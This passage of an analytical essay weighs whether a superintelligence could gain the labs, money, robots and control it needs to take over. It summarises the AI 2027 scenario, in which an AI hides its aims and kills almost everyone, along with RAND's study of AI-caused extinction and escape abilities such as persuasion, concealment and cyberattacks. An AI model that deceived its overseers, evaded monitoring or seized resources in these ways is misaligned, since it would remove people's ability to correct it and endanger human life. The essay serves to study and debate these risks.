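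The two kinds of result are compatible, because TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem and a score to improve. Improving a score may be easier for AI to learn than choosing a research direction. A developer can train a model on millions of problems with a measurable score, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

### From computers to laboratories

The success in TasteVal may not carry over to laboratories. An experiment on a computer does what its code specifies and leaves a complete record, and a researcher can repeat it under nearly identical conditions. An experiment on cells can fail because the cells were contaminated or somebody's technique was poor. Whoever interprets the result has to decide whether the idea or the procedure was at fault, often without a record of what went wrong. Models also have far fewer laboratory records to learn from,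 since scientists seldom publish failures.

Slow experiments also limit how quickly a model can get results, even if it needs fewer of them. Suppose an expert needs ten rounds of experiments to solve a problem and a model needs 2.3 times fewer, or about four. If each round takes an hour, the model finishes in about four hours. If each round is a cell culture that takes a month, the model needs about four months, compared with the expert's ten.

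AI can help researchers answer some questions on a computer instead of in a laboratory, as it already does for protein designers. A superintelligence could do the same wherever it had a simulation it could trust, but it would need experiments to establish that the simulation was trustworthy.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or machine, and the answer depends on what else the factory is short of. Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic, asks the same question about intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The table lists his five limits on what intelligence can achieve, with an example of each. The last column draws on his argument that some of these limits loosen with time.

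| Limit | Example | How greater intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments take months | Find a quicker experiment that answers the same question |
| Lack of data | Physicists have too few collider results to choose between theories | Design better instruments |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three stars orbiting one another | Hardly at all |
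| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trials or make them less necessary |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Genewein and colleagues call the first of these limits the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI may think of a new physical law or biological mechanism at digital speed, but confirming it depends on how fast chemicals react and how quickly machines can move heavy objects. They think this limit matters most if AI first has to overcome a second obstacle, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. For example, they think a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

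That example seems plausible for today's models, but it is a thought experiment, not a result, and it concerns current training methods. A superintelligence might instead learn from raw measurements, which Genewein and colleagues suggest a later system may have to do.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an optimal reasoner would not be omniscient and would have to do experiments. It might also be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents, and could still lose a game if its opponent had a big enough advantage. Ord considers these limits of intelligence itself. He also lists five lower ceilings that an AI might reach first, set by its energy and materials, type of hardware, algorithms, training data, and flaws in the system it started from.

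Experiments can also slow an AI's own improvement. Ord examines the time an AI takes to build a better successor, which then builds the next. Some improvements take seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking technology could take decades. If each round doubled an AI's ability and took at least a month, a year would allow at most 12 rounds, or a 4,096-fold improvement. Ability would still grow exponentially, but the growth rate would level off instead of rising without limit.

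Amodei guesses that, given these limits, AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual speed. He assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory work.

His main evidence is that much of the progress in biology comes from at most a few discoveries a year, often new tools, and that the same small group of researchers often makes them. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of these discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A superintelligence could have noticed this much earlier from published papers. CRISPR is a favourable example, though, because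 we already know that the idea worked, and many ideas that looked equally good on paper presumably failed in the laboratory.

Amodei doubts that AI could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow one another and too many would have to succeed on the first try. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since much of the work could happen in parallel. A common objection is that a system far more intelligent than the one he describes could find ways around these delays. Such a system might well need fewer rounds of experiments, but to finish a project in days it would have to avoid slow experiments altogether.

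## Could a superintelligence obtain what it lacks?

A superintelligence that existed only as a program would start without laboratories, staff or money. Most people who end up with these things also start without them. A biologist who needs a laboratory applies for a grant, and an entrepreneur who needs a factory looks for investors. Many people who fear superintelligence therefore expect it to try to get what it lacks, and to be very good at doing so.

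*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement by AI researchers, lists abilities that would help an AI system escape human control, including persuading people, carrying out cyberattacks, and earning or seizing money and computing power. One kind of access can also lead to another. A system with money could hire staff to run a laboratory, and a system that gives good advice may gain authority without asking for it.

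### The argument from intelligence

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. It argues that a mind much better than ours could acquire what it needs, as people once acquired guns and money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critical review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, describes one step of their argument, in which a system that understood DNA well enough could design new living things, including "self-replicating factories", and rearrange organisms as easily as children rearrange Lego bricks. Such a system might need people only briefly, because it could grow its own equipment.

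Even if living organisms are too complex for anyone ever to fully understand or control, as the reviewer replies, that may not be much protection, because people have often changed organisms they didn't understand. Farmers bred wheat for thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes. But they did it by planting seeds, keeping the best plants and trying again the next year. A superintelligence that only partly understood biology would also need trials, and at first it would need a laboratory and someone to run it.

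### A build-up that everyone permits

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of how people might supply such things. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. Researchers find signs that one of these systems is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo about it to the press. A joint committee of the company and the government then votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

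In the ending that follows, its successor becomes an adviser to politicians and generals. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and most regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay, and the AI directs their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, when people are mainly an obstacle to further building.

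The system hides its aims, but it obtains most of its factories and robots openly. Investors want the profits, workers want the pay and each government wants to stay ahead of the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if the system were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so it does not depend on a superintelligence being able to talk anyone into anything.

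So the scenario is mostly a prediction about people who have a very useful system and can't check its aims. Much depends on what those people decide. If one committee member had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie. In *AI 2027*'s other ending, which starts from the same point, the company slows down and people remain in control.

Predictions about people may be less reliable than predictions about technology. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that those about social effects were wrong overall, even in direction. Kokotajlo has conceded this. This is a single forecast, but every decision to grant access in *AI 2027* is also a prediction about people.

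The dates matter less, because the argument about consent concerns what people do once the system exists, and a later arrival would not change it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. Without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030.

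### The RAND study

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied what killing everyone would require. They worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advises on national security, and Vermeer describes the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this hypothesis. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

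The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. The table divides the last of these in two, because the findings differ.

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the more than 12,000 warheads | Too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and too little ash |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
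| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in sufficient quantity | Somebody would have to make a few hundred million tons and evade international monitoring |

A disease could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion people, it would have to spare fewer than one in 1.6 million. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be deadly enough, but an AI would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves.

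The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that present AI systems are unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own, but could do great damage if people gave them that goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

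A plan that needs four things is much less likely to succeed than a plan that needs one, unless getting one of them helps with the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 30% chance of meeting each of four conditions. If the conditions are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of meeting them all (0.3<sup>4</sup> = 0.0081). But an AI that won people's help could use it to gain control of machines and to build robots that maintain them. If that help raised the chance of each of those to 80%, the chance of meeting all four conditions would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 6%. People who argue that a superintelligence could acquire what it lacks are in effect arguing that the conditions are closely linked.

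### Losing control first

A group that works on existential risk objected in a forum post that the study should have examined how an AI could gain control of humanity, rather than how it could kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the population. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

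The comparison understates what the conquest required. Germany had spent years rearming and had already invaded the Netherlands, and the death toll in Rotterdam does not reflect that effort. The Dutch also had reason to expect that most of them would survive occupation. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would have less reason to surrender, so the AI would still have to conceal its aim, which is part of RAND's third condition.

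The point about time is harder to answer. Several of the obstacles RAND found consist of people noticing and responding, by isolating themselves or inspecting chemical plants. After a permanent loss of control, people might no longer be able to do so. The system could also wait until machines could maintain one another, so it would not have to meet the fourth condition in advance.

This moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, since the system would first have to gain control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Viruses are a poor model of a superintelligence because they don't look for new kinds of access as they spread, but they do show that software can be beyond anyone's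 control without controlling much itself.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject most talk of superintelligence, think the word merges a system's capability with its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They hold that human power comes more from tools and technology than from raw intelligence.

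If capability and power are separate, people can let AI become more capable while limiting the power they give it. Methods include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", a computer security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, an accounting program might be allowed to read a company's invoices but not pay them.

In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But limits that should remain in place may still be removed by the institutions that set them. A bank can change its lending rules even though its customers can't, and *AI 2027* describes a world in which almost every such institution relaxes its rules. Limits can also lapse by accident, as Anthropic's biological filters did.

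Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, agrees in *My AI Opinions* that adoption is very hard but guesses it will take about ten years. Once the personal computer was invaluable for most jobs, it took roughly 20 years to be used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Alexander adds that AI can help organise its own adoption. Companies had to train their staff to use computers, but a sufficiently capable AI could learn how a company already works.

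In November 2026 the two sceptics and Rishi Bommasani restated their position when they announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though their first tests suggest it can't yet do so for open-ended work. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

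They complain that discussion often ends once someone has found a bottleneck. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know whether researchers and regulators could make trials faster. That is sensible for medicine, but it also means that organisational limits are partly a matter of choice, and people who find AI useful will have reasons to loosen them. Speeding up drug trials for everyone's benefit would also shorten the wait for a system with worse intentions.

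### Supply chains and chessboards

The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible and might have harmful goals. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Their writers seem to treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough system can hack. Kaveh argues that duplicating the world's supply chains would mean moving vast amounts of material, and that somebody would notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

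Kaveh also rejects the comparison with chess, where you can be sure a stronger player will beat you even if you don't know how. The comparison does leave out differences in resources, since chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and two pawns would probably lose to a competent beginner with a full set. *AI 2027* resembles a game in which the beginner keeps giving the grandmaster pieces in exchange for generous rewards.

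Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, but some of these objections don't fit it well. The AI in that scenario buys from existing supply chains for about two years instead of duplicating them overnight, and it doesn't need to build factories in secret because governments have asked for them.

Material would not limit the scenario's early stages either. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 24 times the number of industrial robots that factories now install each year. At 70 kilograms each, they would weigh 840,000 tonnes. The car industry makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, which at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 135 million tonnes, about 160 times as much. Converting a small part of that industry would supply enough metal and factory space. Motors, sensors and chips would be harder to obtain in such numbers, and reaching that output within a year would be extremely fast.

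Kaveh's objection is stronger against the end of the scenario. *AI 2027* gives the robot economy a doubling time of somewhat less than a year. If it were eight months, production would grow about fivefold between the end of 2028 and mid-2030, and the total number of robots would reach roughly 50 million. But the scenario has the robot economy filling the special zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, which would require much faster growth. *AI 2027* suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, but such short doubling times would require equipment that nobody has yet developed.

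Better technology might reduce the need for long supply chains. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) suggests that a robot economy could make far more things locally, but uses this as an argument against the takeover described in AI 2027. It argues that a world that had cured cancer and ageing by 2029 would presumably also have much better defences against disease by 2030, perhaps including a wearable device that could make and inject medicines. This is a fair criticism of a story in which only the attacker's technology improves, but the defences would help much less if the system planning the attack had also designed them.

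### Weeks or years

People disagree about this partly because they are judging different events. A lone system that escapes and acts within weeks must get everything it needs before anyone can stop it. In an economy that relies on AI, people might give a system the same things over several years, for ordinary commercial and military reasons. *The Singapore Consensus* counts both as loss of control, whether people cede control passively or lose it to a system that undermines their safeguards.

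Calling a takeover quick can obscure how long it takes. A respondent to a survey by Imagining the Digital Future contrasts a gradual loss of human power with a quick "rogue AI" event, such as the one in *AI 2027*. The takeover in that scenario is quick compared with several decades, but it comes about two and a half years after the AI starts advising the government.

Fast progress in AI research would not necessarily lead to factories being built quickly. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates the bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Cleverer researchers can make better use of scarce computers. In *AI 2027*, automation gets past its bottlenecks because governments waive the rules and people build the first factories.

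The strongest evidence that a lone system could obtain what it lacks concerns computers. OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems without anyone intending it, and small experimental programs have spread across simulated devices. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Dario Amodei warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, the system could reach whatever connected computers hold or control, including a great deal of money. It might also reach existing weapons, depending on how well their command systems were protected.

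In 2026 AI systems have limited access to the physical world. They can control robots that fold laundry, order work from remote laboratories and, if they have money, pay people to do things, all on a far smaller scale than a major industrial project. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Paying that many people $100,000 a year each would cost about $12.5 billion a year. A superintelligence might be able to earn or steal that much, but recruiting the workers and building them somewhere to work would take more than a few weeks, and it could hardly do so unnoticed. To succeed within weeks, it would therefore need a plan that required far less labour or used something people had already built.

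The evidence from 2026 for an economy that relies on AI is mixed. Companies have strong reasons to give AI more to do, and armed forces are using it in missile warning, though no government argues for letting it launch nuclear weapons. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Institutions can evidently refuse useful technology, sometimes when accepting it would do more good. It is less clear that they would refuse it if they thought a rival country was about to overtake them, as in *AI 2027*.

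People who already have power might also deliberately give a superintelligence access to laboratories and weapons. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. A superintelligence working for a government would not have to earn money or deceive anyone to use these resources, but it could pursue only what the government wanted unless it misled its owners or escaped their control.

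The sceptics may also expect AI to end up with considerable power. One reader of an interview with Narayanan, writing in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, took him to be imagining a gradual path to systems that could run a whole company without human input. If that reading is right, Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagree less about whether AI will get access than about whether people could revoke it. Audits and cut-offs work only while an organisation can manage without the system, which becomes harder once it has dismissed the people who used to do the work.
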